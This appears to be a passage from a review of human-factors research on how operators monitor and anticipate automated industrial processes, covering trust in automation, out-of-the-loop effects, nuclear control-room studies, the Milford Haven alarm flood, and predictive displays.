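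In 1992, Lee and Moray asked people to rate their trust in the automatic controllers as they worked. Trust fell when faults occurred and took time to recover, but trust alone did not explain when people took over. In their 1994 study, people tended to use automatic control when they trusted it more than their own ability, and manual control when they trusted themselves more. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where the operators switched to manual at night unless a manager was present, so people do act on such preferences outside the laboratory.

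Muir and Moray reported in 1996 that people's trust in automation depended mainly on how competent it seemed. Any sign of incompetence reduced trust, even one that did not affect the plant's output. Distrust of one function spread to other functions of the same component, but not to separate components. The more people trusted a controller, the less they monitored it.

Both findings point to a problem for the operator of the fouled cooler. The controller holds the temperature at exactly 70 °C, so it seems more than competent, and an operator who judges it by its results will trust it and attend to other things while its margin runs out. An operator who is out of practice at manual control is also less confident about taking over and so, by Lee and Moray's account, more likely to leave the controller on longer. The operator most needs to judge how long a competent controller can keep succeeding,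 which a rating of trust does not measure.

### The out-of-the-loop problem

People who have been watching automation are worse at detecting problems and taking over than people who have been controlling the process themselves. By the 1990s researchers called this the out-of-the-loop problem. Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested whether a loss of situation awareness could explain it. Participants did a navigation task with an expert system, a program that only advised some of them and made the decisions for others. The program then failed, and everyone had to continue without it.

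People who had worked with full automation took longer to reach a decision after the failure, and their situation awareness had been lower before it. They had noticed the basic facts as well as the others had, but they understood less well what those facts meant. Endsley and Kiris attributed this mostly to the change from actively working out a decision to passively receiving one. The declines were smaller among people who kept some part in the decisions.

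Greater vigilance would not solve this problem. An operator may check the cooling valve regularly, see that it is 85% open, and still not realise what that implies, because nobody has needed to work it out for months. The experiment also fits Bainbridge's claim that operators keep a useful picture in mind because they use it to make decisions.

Kerstholt and Passenier found something similar with 30 maritime students in 2000. Some students had to enter values for the systems in trouble before a computer gave its diagnosis, while for others the computer did everything. The advice was the same, but students with the fully automatic version took more wrong actions. When the experimenters removed the computer's help, the students who had entered values diagnosed problems in a more orderly way.

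### Feeling the automation's commands

If controllers anticipate better because they know their own commands, monitors might also anticipate better when they receive the automation's commands directly. In *Embodied Supervision*, Gilbert, Krishnan and Gillespie (2024) tested this with two linked joysticks. An operator used one joystick to make a cursor follow a moving target. The participant, acting as supervisor, saw the cursor and three moving targets and had to indicate which target the operator was following.

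The joystick's position set the cursor's speed, so it showed where the cursor was about to go. If the operator moves the stick in proportion to the remaining distance, with a factor K, a supervisor who knows the stick's position can estimate

target position = cursor position + stick position / K

In a computer simulation, this estimate was about 30% closer to the true target than the cursor's position alone, even though the simulated operator reacted with a short delay.

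Ten people then tried the task in three ways: without the command, with the second joystick moving in view beside them, and with a hand resting on it.

| Access to the command | Correct target | Delay in noticing a switch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.6% of the time | 0.61 s |
| Seen | 84.7% of the time | 0.56 s |
| Felt | 88.3% of the time | 0.49 s |

Feeling the command gave significantly better accuracy than seeing it. Feeling it improved accuracy by less than two percentage points over having no command at all, and Gilbert and colleagues do not report that difference as significant. The operator also happened to follow the target less accurately when the joysticks were linked, which made the supervisor's job harder and makes that comparison less clear. Some participants said they ignored the moving joystick or found it distracting when they could only see it.

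In this study a person played the part of the automation, nothing broke down, and the delays were fractions of a second. The study still suggests that making a command available to people is different from getting them to use it. Most control rooms can already display a valve's position, so the operator of the fouled cooler probably has the command available. It is unclear whether feeling the valve open over an hour and a half would help, since the operator would have to notice a movement far slower than any in this experiment.

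### Does more automation make failures worse?

Endsley and Kiris's result suggests that the degree of automation matters, as well as whether there is any. Researchers use the term for how much of the sensing, interpreting, deciding and acting a machine does. For the fouled cooler, a computer could plot the valve's opening, diagnose fouling, recommend the standby cooler, or start it without the operator's approval. Each step takes over more of the operator's work than the last, and if Bainbridge is right, each should leave the operator less prepared for when the computer is wrong.

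Christopher Wickens and his colleagues call this trade-off the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder. In 2014 Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues tested it by combining 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation and by result, then calculated how well the two rankings agreed. Scores range from +1, when results always rose with more automation, to −1, when they always fell.

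| Measure | Experiments | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

The averages agree with the lumberjack effect, but they combine mixed results, including some experiments with no trade-off. They also reflect only how the conditions ranked. A score of −0.34 does not show whether operators with more automation took two seconds or two minutes longer to recover.

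The most striking result in the analysis concerns the step from interpreting to deciding. In experiments that compared automation on either side of this step, the score for performance after a breakdown was −0.90. If this result holds, designers could let a machine analyse the situation but should leave people some part in choosing the action. However, the figure appears to come from only two experiments, whose scores of −0.82 and −1 average to about that, so it is only a promising lead.

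Most participants in the 18 experiments were students, so Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested licensed operating crews in a full-scope nuclear simulator, which reproduces a whole control room. Eight crews worked through test procedures with a computerized procedure system at four degrees of automation, from manual upward. During each scenario a relief valve stuck open, and the crew had to close another valve to stop the loss of pressure and coolant.

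More automation did not make the crews worse at handling the stuck valve or reduce their workload. Their situation awareness had been predicted to decline with more automation, but it improved. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that designers of complex plants should be wary of relying on the lumberjack effect. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, they had already questioned whether such models helped designers.

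In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues accepted that their own evidence lacked real operators in realistic settings, but denied that Jamieson and Skraaning's study filled the gap. The study did not measure routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off between routine performance and performance when automation failed. Its eight crews might also have been too few to reveal a real difference. The crews had reported more out-of-the-loop trouble as automation increased, and Wickens and colleagues thought that Jamieson and Skraaning had dismissed this.

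Jamieson and Skraaning answered each point in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020) and kept to their conclusion. They addressed the number of crews by adding data from two more scenarios, and still found no effect on response time or task performance. This fairly answers the charge that they had missed a large effect, though it cannot rule out a small one. They were more cautious about the crews' own reports, which might reflect dislike of an unfamiliar system. That is possible, but the reports are also the most direct evidence of the experience of being out of the loop, and they came from the experts whose involvement was the point of the study.

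The two sides also disagree about the improvement in situation awareness. After each scenario the crews rated how important various measurements had been, and Jamieson and Skraaning compared these ratings with those of experts. Wickens and colleagues object that an operator can know that a valve's state is important without knowing whether the valve is open. The objection is sound, and it applies even more strongly to anticipation, because no one asked the crews during a scenario to predict, for example, the pressure in ten minutes. More automation may have helped the crews recognize which measurements mattered, but the ratings cannot show whether it helped them anticipate anything.

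The remaining objection, from Wickens and colleagues, is that a proper test needs the automation itself to stop or give bad advice. In the nuclear study, the relief valve stuck, while the computerized procedure system worked as designed until it reached a step it could not complete. Skraaning and Jamieson's *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024) uses three aviation events to argue that this definition of failure is too narrow, because automation can also fail when it receives false readings or meets conditions its designers did not plan for.

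Their argument is the stronger one for process plants. The controller of the fouled cooler never breaks down. It correctly reads the temperature and opens the valve, and it holds the set point for as long as anyone could. On the narrow definition, the automation has not failed even at minute 100, when the valve is fully open and the operator has to take over a reactor that is starting to heat up.

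## How experienced operators stay ahead of the plant: control-room studies from the 1990s

The position of the cooling valve shows for more than an hour that the fouled reactor is running out of margin, but only an operator with a reason to look at it will notice. In most laboratory studies of monitoring, the experimenter decides what people should watch, whereas operators in a real control room have to choose from hundreds of variables. In the 1990s, researchers went into nuclear power stations to find out how operators choose.

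### Watching a plant where something is always changing

Mumaw, Roth, Vicente and Burns describe this work in *There is more to monitoring a nuclear power plant* (2000). An earlier paper from the project, *Operator monitoring during normal operations* (1997), reports that the team observed and interviewed 27 operators at two plants for over 200 hours. Roth writes in *Finishing the Interface Design* that both plants were in Canada. One had an older control room with almost entirely hard-wired instruments, and the other had slightly more computer technology.

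Mumaw and colleagues found that so much changed during a quiet shift that the operators' main difficulty was deciding which findings to pursue. This is nearly the opposite of a vigilance experiment, in which very little happens, though many people had assumed the two were alike. Bainbridge's half-hour limit on effective watching may therefore not apply to these operators. But a busy operator can still miss a fault by following up the wrong reading.

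Operators at both plants found ways to make monitoring easier, a practice Roth calls "finishing the design". They reduced meaningless changes on the displays, made important information stand out, and created information that the designers had not provided. They set up extra alarms, left themselves notes, and wrote later readings on printed copies of screens.

Some of these methods help operators predict. Suppose the operator of the fouled cooler sees that the valve is 60% open and expects it to reach 70% in 20 minutes. With a temporary alarm set at 70%, the operator can attend to other work. If the alarm sounds after 20 minutes, the fouling is as steady as the operator thought, but if it sounds after 10, the fouling is speeding up and less time remains. A reading written on a printed screen also lets the operator work out a rate of change when the display shows only the latest value.

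Operators who use these methods risk forgetting to remove a temporary alarm or silencing a nuisance alarm that would later have given a useful warning.

*How do operators monitor a complex, dynamic work domain?* (Vicente, Roth and Mumaw, 2001) reports a follow-up study of 11 operators, observed for about 88 hours in a newer, computer-based control room. These operators mostly used the same strategies but carried them out differently. A computer can show the same variable over different periods and beside different variables, which should help operators look ahead. However, they must know which page to open, and a few screens can show only a small part of the plant at once.

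### Readings that are normal but unexpected

Mumaw and colleagues describe monitoring as active problem solving because operators look for particular things, guided by what they know and expect. O’Hara, Brown and colleagues, in *The Effects of Interface Management Tasks on Crew Performance and Safety*, a report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, explain that a prediction can direct an operator's attention, just as a flashing light or a loud alarm can. The operator uses a mental model and an understanding of the plant's present state to predict what should happen next, then checks the instruments that would confirm it.

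O'Hara and colleagues distinguish abnormal findings, which depart from how the plant should run, from unexpected ones, which depart from the operator's current understanding of the plant. Suppose the heated tank is in manual at 60 °C and the operator opens the steam valve by 10 percentage points. The temperature should rise by 4.4 °C in ten minutes. If it is still 60 °C by then, the valve may have stuck or the sensor may have failed, but no alarm will sound because 60 °C is a normal reading. The operator will notice the problem only if they predicted the rise.

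Operators plan a response when a finding is abnormal, but when it is unexpected they should look for an explanation. O'Hara and colleagues warn that operators may instead explain away a reading that does not fit their picture of the plant. Operators also have good reasons to doubt an alarm and seek confirmation first, since real emergencies are rare and an unnecessary shutdown is expensive. Seeking confirmation is usually sensible, but in the runaway reactor it would use up some of the 11.6 minutes available for starting the emergency cooling.

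### A level that first moves the wrong way

An operator without such knowledge can make serious mistakes when controlling the water level in a steam generator. In a pressurised-water nuclear plant, hot water from the reactor runs through thousands of tubes inside this vessel and boils a separate supply of water around them. The steam drives a turbine, and pumps replace the lost water with cooler feedwater. The protection system shuts the reactor down if the level falls too low, and water may get into the turbine if it rises too high.

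The boiling water is full of steam bubbles, so the level depends on the volume of the bubbles as well as the amount of water. When an operator adds cool feedwater, some of the bubbles collapse and the level falls at first, even though the vessel now holds more water. Engineers call this shrink. The opposite effect, swell, occurs when the turbine draws more steam. The pressure drops, more water boils and the existing bubbles expand, so the level rises for a while even though the vessel is losing water.

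A simple equation for the change in level after an increase in feedwater is

y(t) = r·t − b(1 − e^(−t/τ))

Here r is the rate at which the extra water raises the level, b is the total drop from the collapsing bubbles, and τ is the time constant of that collapse. Suppose r is 1 percentage point of level a minute, b is 6 points, and τ is 2 minutes.

| Minutes after adding feedwater | Straight line from minute 1 | True change in level |
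|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.4 points | −1.4 points |
| 2 | −2.2 | −1.8 |
| 4 | −3.8 | −1.2 |
| 6 | −5.5 | +0.3 |
| 10 | −8.7 | +4.0 |

Extending the trend in a straight line gave the wrong size of change for the heated tank and the runaway reactor, and for the steam generator it also gives the wrong direction. An operator who trusts the trend and adds the same amount of feedwater again at minute 2 will push the level down to 3.1 points below its starting value, instead of 1.8. By minute 10 the level will be rising almost twice as fast as it would without the second increase. The operator may then cut the feedwater sharply, which makes the level swell further before it falls.

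Emilie Roth and David Woods analysed this task in the 1980s, when operators often controlled the feedwater by hand while starting up a plant. The operator has to tell a passing shrink or swell from a lasting gain or loss of water. The most direct way is to ignore the level and compare the feedwater going in with the steam going out. If more is going in, the level will eventually rise, whatever it is doing now. But flow meters tend to be least accurate at the low flows of a start-up, when the operator most needs them.

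### Acting before the alarm

Catherine Burns, who had worked on the nuclear study, applied the idea of active monitoring to oil and chemical plants. *Towards proactive monitoring in the petrochemical industry* (2006) argues that the best protection against unanticipated events is an operator who notices small changes and responds to them. In her scheme, the operator detects a deviation, predicts the problem it will lead to, and acts to compensate.

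For the fouled cooler, the operator would notice that the valve is 60% open instead of the usual 50%, work out when it will be fully open, and start the standby cooler before then.

In *Proactive Supervisory Decision Support from Trend-Based Monitoring of Autonomous and Automated Systems*, Smallman and Cook (2013) expanded the three steps into a detailed sequence of tasks and decisions. They drew partly on interviews at an oil refinery and a chemical plant in Texas, and compared this proactive monitoring with the reactive monitoring they found in practice. A reactive operator waits for an alarm and then diagnoses the problem under time pressure, often while more alarms arrive. A proactive operator decides beforehand what to check and monitors to test a hypothesis, such as that the process is stable.

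One weakness they list is that the proactive approach depends on watching the right indicators. An operator who tests the reactor's stability by watching its temperature will find it stable for 100 minutes. Having a plan makes this mistake worse because the operator looks at fewer other things.

Another weakness, which they do not list, is that proactive operators act on small deviations, many of which need no action. The machineman on Attwood's paper machine acted early and often, and he spent six hours undoing a correct adjustment. In the steam generator, an operator who compensates promptly for a falling level can cause the problem. Acting early is better only if the prediction behind it is right. The comparison of the two styles rests on interviews and analysis of the work, and nobody tested whether proactive operators get better results.

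Smallman and Cook report that experts already know the advantages of being proactive, but that their displays make it difficult. Most control screens copy the engineers' diagram of pipes and instruments and cover it with live numbers. To see a trend, an operator has to remember earlier numbers and compare them with the current ones. People also overestimate how much they can pick out of a cluttered screen, so they ask for more numbers on it. Smallman and Cook were designing a replacement display for a control-system manufacturer at the time, but the printed screens in the nuclear plants support their complaint.

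### 275 alarms at Milford Haven

On the morning of 24 July 1994, a severe electrical storm upset several units at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales. Staff shut down most of the affected plant but kept running the catalytic cracking unit, which breaks heavy oil into lighter products. About five hours later, some 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded. Twenty-six people had minor injuries.

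The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, found that a valve at the outlet of one vessel had stuck shut while the control system showed it as open. Liquid kept flowing in until the vessel was full, then escaped through the pressure-relief system into the pipes leading to the flare, which burns off unwanted gas. The flare system could not handle so much liquid, and an outlet pipe broke.

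In the last 10.7 minutes before the explosion, the two operators received 275 alarms, or one every 2.3 seconds. If each operator had needed only 10 seconds to read an alarm and decide what to do, together they could have dealt with 128, fewer than half. By then they had no realistic chance of working out from the alarms what was happening.

The operators had a much better chance in the preceding hours, because more liquid was entering the vessel than leaving it and it was certain to fill. But to predict this, they would have had to doubt the valve indication and work out the flows from several screens while dealing with the effects of the storm. The investigators found that the control-room displays gave no adequate overview of the process, and recommended displays that do, including, where appropriate, a running balance of the material going in and coming out.

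The important flow is easier to pick out after an explosion than before one, but the problem extended beyond one refinery. Shorrock, a human factors specialist in air traffic management, lists Milford Haven among many accidents that involved alarm handling, and names floods of alarms and poor prioritization among the usual faults. Herdt (2021) reports in *Using Eye-tracking to Acknowledge Attended Alarms* that a 1983 study by Kragt and Bonten at a fertilizer plant found that operators took action after only 7% of alarms.

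Operators also learn little from an alarm they already expected. Herdt therefore tested a system that made alarms quieter and less conspicuous when the person had already been looking at the relevant variable. Twenty-four people watched a simulated chemical plant and marked any alarms they saw coming, while keeping another variable within limits. They liked the system, but it did not improve their control of the other variable. In many trials they predicted no alarms, perhaps because the control task took most of their attention. The operators at Milford Haven had a similar difficulty on a larger scale, since coping with present trouble left them little time to foresee what would come next.

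### Displays that show why the plant is changing

Burns proposed ecological interface design as a way to support proactive monitoring. Designers who use this method first analyse how the plant works, then draw its important relationships on the screen as shapes. For example, a display might show the flows into and out of a vessel as two bars joined by a line that tilts when the flows are unequal. The operator can then see that material is building up without subtracting one number from another. Such a display could have helped at Milford Haven if it had used a measured outflow rather than one inferred from the faulty valve indication.

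In *Providing Operator Support during Monitoring for Unanticipated Events through Ecological Interface Design*, Lau, Jamieson and colleagues (2008) tested ecological displays with six licensed crews in a full-scope simulator of the boiling-water reactor the crews ran at work. The new displays covered only the steam and turbine side of the plant, so the results come from one operator in each crew.

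Each crew used three sets of displays. The traditional set was a computerised copy of the plant's old wall panels. The advanced set kept the same plant diagrams but added small trend graphs and some graphics that combined several variables. The third set was ecological. Alarm information looked the same in all three. Operators could resolve the faults by following procedures in only three of the six scenarios.

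The experimenters also split each scenario at the first alarm. This makes the study unusually relevant to anticipation, because before the alarm an operator could find the fault only by noticing that something was wrong. Specialists had listed in advance the actions and signs of problem solving that would make up a good response, and a process expert watched the operators and awarded points for them.

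Operators scored markedly better with the ecological displays when monitoring for unanticipated events before the first alarm. For the other combinations of fault and phase, the type of display made no clear difference. Lau and colleagues had expected ecological displays to help in general, and most of all with unfamiliar faults, so the results confirm only part of their prediction. With just six operators, the study could also have missed a real advantage in the other conditions.

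The score does not show whether operators were better at projecting the plant's future state. Someone could earn points by spotting an unequal flow without knowing when a tank would overflow. In a slow process, though, noticing the imbalance early may be most of what an operator needs, since it leaves time to calculate when the overflow will happen.

### Cues that operators cannot easily explain

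Some anticipation seems to involve no calculation or deliberate plan. Woods and Hollnagel describe a training-simulator study of nuclear operators in the year after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. The observers noticed that one operator would move to the reactor displays at the right time, but they could not tell what had prompted him. When the observers asked, the operators gave only vague answers.

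In psychology, a cue is a link in memory between a feature of a situation and an event. For example, an electricity controller may recognize the likely fault immediately from a certain pattern of failed circuit breakers. Sturman, Wiggins and colleagues (2019), in *Control Room Operators’ Cue Utilization Predicts Cognitive Resource Consumption*, studied cue use in 38 controllers from four Australian power-distribution control rooms, who averaged nearly nine years in the job.

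Participants first took an online test with five kinds of task. In one, they had to find the main problem in a diagram of a substation as quickly as possible. In another, they had limited time to open items of information about a problem. People who use cues well tend to choose the most useful items, while others are more likely to open them in the order listed.

The researchers then measured the controllers at work during two 20-minute periods, using eye-tracking glasses and a forehead sensor. The sensor recorded oxygen levels in the front of the brain, which tend to rise with mental effort. In both periods, these levels rose less in controllers with higher cue scores, even after the researchers accounted for how busy each controller felt.

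Sturman and colleagues had also expected the better cue users to look at fewer places and scan less widely, because they would know where to look. They found no significant difference in eye movements, so it is less clear how cues saved effort, if they did. A smaller rise in oxygen could also mean that a controller was trying less hard, and the study did not record who detected faults sooner or predicted events better. The study gives a reason to think that experienced operators with good cues have more attention to spare for looking ahead, but no evidence that they use it for that.

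### Skilled operators and poor forecasters

The operators in these studies seem far more capable than the people in the forecasting experiments, who underestimated growth and expected trends to flatten. Unlike the Leiden students, nuclear operators have months of training and years of experience in the same control room.

Unlike the students, operators rarely have to name a future value. They can often replace a difficult forecast with an easy comparison. With a temporary alarm, they only have to notice whether it sounds early, and with the feedwater and steam flows side by side, they only have to see which is larger. Experienced operators may therefore be no better than students at extending a curve by eye, and may simply have arranged their work so that they do it less often.

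In other ways the operator's job is harder. *Advanced Applications in Process Control and Training Needs* points out that operators have to track many interacting variables, judge how fast each is changing, and infer the plant's state from abstract signs on a screen. The forecasting experiments included almost none of this.

The biggest difference is that laboratory researchers compared every forecast with a right answer, while the field researchers recorded what operators did and why but did not report how often the operators' expectations came true. It is harder for an observer to notice a deviation that everyone in the room has missed than to notice someone writing down a reading. Most missed deviations on a normal shift also have no consequences, so poor anticipation may go undetected. Good strategies do not guarantee good results, either. Bainbridge's steelworks operators planned differently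 from students but controlled the power about equally well.

The nuclear simulator test comes closest to combining the two kinds of research because it scored trained people on a realistic task. The same operators did better before the first alarm with a different display than with conventional screens. They had therefore been missing things on the conventional screens that they were able to notice, so how far ahead an expert can see depends partly on the display.

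A more direct test would be to ask licensed operators, in the middle of a scenario, to predict a particular level or pressure ten minutes ahead. They should forecast much worse without their notes and extra alarms if their skill depends mainly on those aids. If it depends on what they know about the plant, they should do worst on faults that make the plant behave in ways they have never seen.

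## Showing operators the predicted future: from fast-time models to early alarm warnings

Notes and temporary alarms help operators check a forecast, but the operators still have to make it themselves. A predictive display makes the forecast for them, showing calculated future values of the process beside the present and past ones, often as a curve that continues the trend graph to the right. Such displays seem well suited to slow processes, because a computer can easily calculate the delayed responses that people find hard to picture. Engineers have worked on them since the 1950s, but the evidence from process control is thinner and more mixed than the evidence from simulated vehicles, where novices have performed remarkably well with them.

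### Running the process ahead of time

A predictive display repeats a short cycle:

1. Instruments measure the present state of the process.
2. The computer sets a model of the process to that state.
3. The computer runs the model much faster than real time, with some assumption about future inputs.
4. The screen shows the result.
5. The computer resets the model to the latest measurements and starts again.

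Engineers call this a fast-time model. Goillau's Loughborough doctoral thesis, *Developments in Predictive Displays for Discrete and Continuous Tasks* (1978), quotes the figures that Kelley, the display's inventor, gave for one version. The model ran 500 times faster than the process and restarted 50 times a second, so each cycle lasted 20 milliseconds. Resetting took 1 millisecond, and the other 19 covered the next 9.5 seconds of the process.

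*A Fundamental Study of Predictive Display Systems* (Warner, 1969), a report for NASA, classifies displays by the assumption in step 3. On-line prediction assumes that the operator will leave the controls as they are. Off-line prediction assumes some change, such as the control returning to neutral after a short lag. In exploratory prediction, the operator tries a setting on the model and applies it to the real process only if the predicted curve looks right. Supervisory prediction is for a process under automatic control, so the model has to include the controller.

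An exploratory display would have helped the operator who overcorrected the heated tank on the way to 70 °C. Before the unnecessary second valve move at minute 10, the operator could have used the display to compare moving the valve with leaving it alone.

| Minutes after the first move | Leave the valve alone | Open it 3.9 points further |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 62.2 °C | 62.2 °C |
| 20 | 65.3 °C | 67.0 °C |
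| 30 | 67.1 °C | 71.3 °C |
| 50 | 68.9 °C | 75.4 °C |
| 70 | 69.6 °C | 76.9 °C |

To draw these curves, the computer needs a record of recent valve moves as well as the present readings.

On-line prediction can give the same comparison, but the operator must move the valve to see the second curve. A brief trial move does little harm in a large tank. In a simulated spacecraft rendezvous that Warner describes, however, operators used 16% to 30% less fuel with off-line prediction than with on-line prediction, where every trial move also moved the spacecraft.

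A computer can also forecast without any model of the process, by extending the recent curve:

forecast = y + y′h + y″h²/2

Here y is the present value, y′ is its rate of change, y″ is the rate at which y′ is changing, and h is how far ahead the forecast looks. These are the first terms of a Taylor series. Applied to the tank ten minutes after the operator opened the valve by 10 points, the formula predicts a rise of 12.2 °C at minute 30. The true rise is 14.3 °C, so this is much better than the straight line's 20.0 °C. For minute 50 it predicts 4.4 °C, against a true 17.9 °C, because the calculated curve peaks and then falls, which the real temperature never does.

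### From submarines to process plants

In the early 1950s Ziebolz and Paynter proposed using a fast-time model to control a system automatically. Kelley kept the model but replaced the automatic controller with a person. Ziebolz had worked on process control, but most later research was on vehicles. Kelley's predictive display made it simple to level out a simulated submarine after a change of depth, a task that was virtually impossible without it. In a moon landing that Fargel and Ulbrich simulated in 1963, a typist with a predictive display did better after a few tries than test pilots and astronauts without one.

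These results apply more to beginners than to experts. Goillau notes that several researchers found that people without the display eventually performed about as well as those with it, but took much longer to get there. In 1970, Rouse had people guide three simulated aircraft at once. The display made no significant difference, and they ignored it completely when they were overloaded.

The vehicle tasks also suited the method because engineers can describe how a spacecraft moves much more exactly than how a fouled reactor behaves. *Safety, Efficiency, and Mental Workload of Predictive Display in Simulated Teledriving*, a recent study of remote driving, describes displays that predict a vehicle's movement over a few hundred milliseconds to compensate for late video. But it reports that they offset the effects of the delay only in part.

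By the late 1970s a few process companies were trying the idea. The chemical company ICI was developing a program for an ammonia soda plant whose operators had trouble managing the stocks in five storage tanks. An operator could type in a change of throughput and see the predicted tank levels up to 12 hours ahead, which left time to think. Operators could use this exploratory prediction to find, for example, a way of shutting down without emptying or overfilling a tank.

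### A reactor with a one-minute forecast

Goillau tested whether predictive displays help people run a chemical process. Sixteen students and research workers controlled a simulated reactor for five minutes at a time, adjusting the inflow, outflow and heating or cooling to make as much product as possible. Production was highest with the tank full and the temperature at 50 degrees, and stopped below 25 degrees or above 75.

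Every participant worked without a forecast, with an accurate one and with a crude one. The accurate forecast came from running the same simulation ahead to show the temperature over the next minute. The crude one extended a curve drawn through the last three temperatures. For half the participants, the temperature of the incoming liquid drifted randomly by up to 10 degrees.

Overall, people made no more product with the accurate forecast than with none, and significantly less with the crude forecast. Average output was highest with the accurate forecast when the incoming temperature varied, and highest with no forecast when it was steady, but this pattern was not statistically significant. Goillau suggests that the steady version was too easy for people to need help, because the temperature drifted toward 50 degrees by itself once the reaction had started.

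The crude forecast failed because Goillau had not smoothed the readings. If readings come one second apart, an error of a tenth of a degree in the latest one changes the apparent slope by a tenth of a degree per second. Over a one-minute forecast, that grows to an error of 6 degrees, and the curvature term magnifies it far more. Participants complained that the curve swung about and confused them. One coped by imagining a line through the middle of the swings, so he was doing the smoothing the computer should have done.

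Two participants asked for a forecast of the production rate instead of the temperature, because they were trying to make product. An accurate forecast of the wrong variable is a danger in a plant. For the fouled cooler, even a perfect half-hour forecast of the temperature would have stayed flat for more than an hour.

### Four pens on a recorder

In Goillau's last experiment, at Warren Spring Laboratory in Britain, experienced operators ran a 90-gallon batch reactor with real pumps, valves and heating coils. The reactor held water instead of the chemicals, and a computer simulated the reaction and supplied its heat through a steam coil.

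The predictive display was a modified paper chart recorder with four pens. The lowest pen drew the present value, and the other three drew the values expected 10, 20 and 30 seconds later. After trouble with noise, Goillau used only a straight-line projection of smoothed readings. Four operators saw forecasts of temperature and four saw forecasts of pH, which changed faster. Each operator also ran batches without forecasts.

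| Forecast variable | Average profit per batch without forecast | With forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | £80 | £138 |
| pH | £70 | £78 |

All four operators made more profit with the temperature forecast, and the gain was statistically significant. Straight-line forecasts are less reliable for variables that change direction quickly, such as pH. The gain with the pH forecast was not significant, and two of the four operators made less profit with it.

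The operators thought the temperature pens were nice to look at but of little practical use. Goillau proposes that they took in the information without being aware of it. That is possible, since skilled people often cannot explain what guides them, but the experiment cannot rule out simpler explanations. Operators knew when they had the new recorder and competed keenly over their scores, so they may have watched the temperature more closely on those runs. Profit depended on batch length and the use of steam, water and chemicals as well as on temperature control, and the improvement in temperature control just missed statistical significance.

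If the pens did help, it may have been because they showed the rate of change clearly, rather than because they forecast the temperature. They stood in line one above the other when the temperature was steady and spread apart as soon as it began to move. Their 30-second projection showed little of what a new setting would do, because the reactor took 40 seconds to a minute to respond to a control change.

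### Rates and times on the screen

Yin, Pang and colleagues (2011), in *Comparing Rate-of-Change Cues in Trend Displays for a Process Control System*, tested the value of a simple rate-of-change cue. On an ordinary trend graph, the operator has to judge the rate of change from the slope. In a simulated process, university students used trend graphs with the rate added as either a number or a linear shape. The added cues improved performance, and the linear shape improved it most.

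This fits how nuclear operators make their work easier by replacing a difficult judgment with something they can see at once. It also suggests that displaying a rate could be a simpler alternative to a full predictive display, because a rate requires no model of the process and does not predict the distant future. The operator still has to know whether the rate will last, and the early rates were identical for the electric and steam-heated tanks.

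Project managers routinely compare the progress of work with a schedule. Parush, Shtub and Shavit (2001) drew on this practice in *The Application of Project control Techniques to Process Control*. They designed displays of time-related information for a simulated power plant, some with predictions and some without. Participants had to detect and deal with local faults and faults affecting the whole system. Time-related information significantly shortened response times, with or without predictions.

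The study therefore supports showing operators how the plant has changed over time. Its support for showing them the predicted future is much weaker, because displays without a prediction also shortened response times. A designer who compares a predictive display with a screen of numbers alone may credit the forecast with a benefit that came from the trend graph beside it.

Most control screens, however, are plant diagrams, not trend graphs. In *Predictive Displays for a Process-Control Schematic Interface*, Yin, Wickens and colleagues (2015) asked how to put predictions on such a diagram. Operators would then not have to choose the right trend page before seeing a forecast.

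### Alarms that arrive early

Another way to spare operators that choice is to have the computer monitor all the variables and report only those heading toward a limit. In *Proactive alarms monitoring using predictive technologies*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2013) built such a scheme to help operators make sense of alarm floods. *Design and Applications of Trend Monitoring System for Critical Process Variables* describes a similar system that engineers have put to practical use. It raises predictive alarms using an autoregressive model, which forecasts a variable from a weighted combination of its recent values.

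Adhitya, Cheng and colleagues (2014) ran the most informative test of early warnings in *Quantifying the Effectiveness of an Alarm Management System through Human Factors Studies*. In it, 61 chemical engineering students monitored a simulated depropanizer, a tall column that separates propane and similar light hydrocarbons from heavier ones. The column had 23 measured variables, eight of them with alarms. In each scenario something went wrong, such as a failing pump or a loss of heating, and the student had to pick the cause from a list of nine options as quickly and accurately as possible.

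Each student diagnosed three faults with ordinary alarms alone and three with early warnings added to them. The warnings appeared in an extra panel and in the alarm list, with the computer's predicted time for each alarm. The first fault in each condition was practice and did not count. A correct answer scored 1, a wrong answer from the right part of the column scored 0.5, and any other answer scored 0.

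The warnings came an average of 28 seconds before the alarms. The table compares the 122 diagnoses in each condition. The times exclude six exceptionally slow answers.

| | Ordinary alarms | With early warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to diagnosis | 144 s | 124 s |
| Median time to diagnosis | 126 s | 101 s |
| Average accuracy, from 0 to 1 | 0.70 | 0.65 |

Students reached an answer 20 seconds sooner with the warnings, a difference that was statistically significant, though not overwhelmingly so. The difference in accuracy was not significant, but about 77% of the students rated the warnings as helpful.

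### Why earlier is not the same as clearer

An early warning contains the same information as the alarm that follows it. A student may learn at second 13 instead of second 25 that a temperature is too low, but neither message gives the cause. Earlier notice can therefore matter little. In the experiment, loss of hot oil and fouling of the reboiler, the heater at the foot of the column, set off the same three alarms in the same order. Students could tell the two faults apart by checking the flow of hot oil, which is zero only in the first case. That flow had no alarm, so no warning could point to it.

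The slightly lower accuracy may be chance. Adhitya and colleagues also suggest a speed-accuracy trade-off, in which people make more mistakes when they answer faster. The failing pump illustrates how this could happen. With ordinary alarms, students answered after 174 seconds on average, when five alarms had sounded. With warnings, they answered after 153 seconds, when the computer had announced six. They had been told of more alarms but had seen 21 seconds less of how the column was actually behaving. Their average accuracy was 0.60, compared with 0.73 for students without warnings. This was the largest gap for any fault, but it was not statistically significant.

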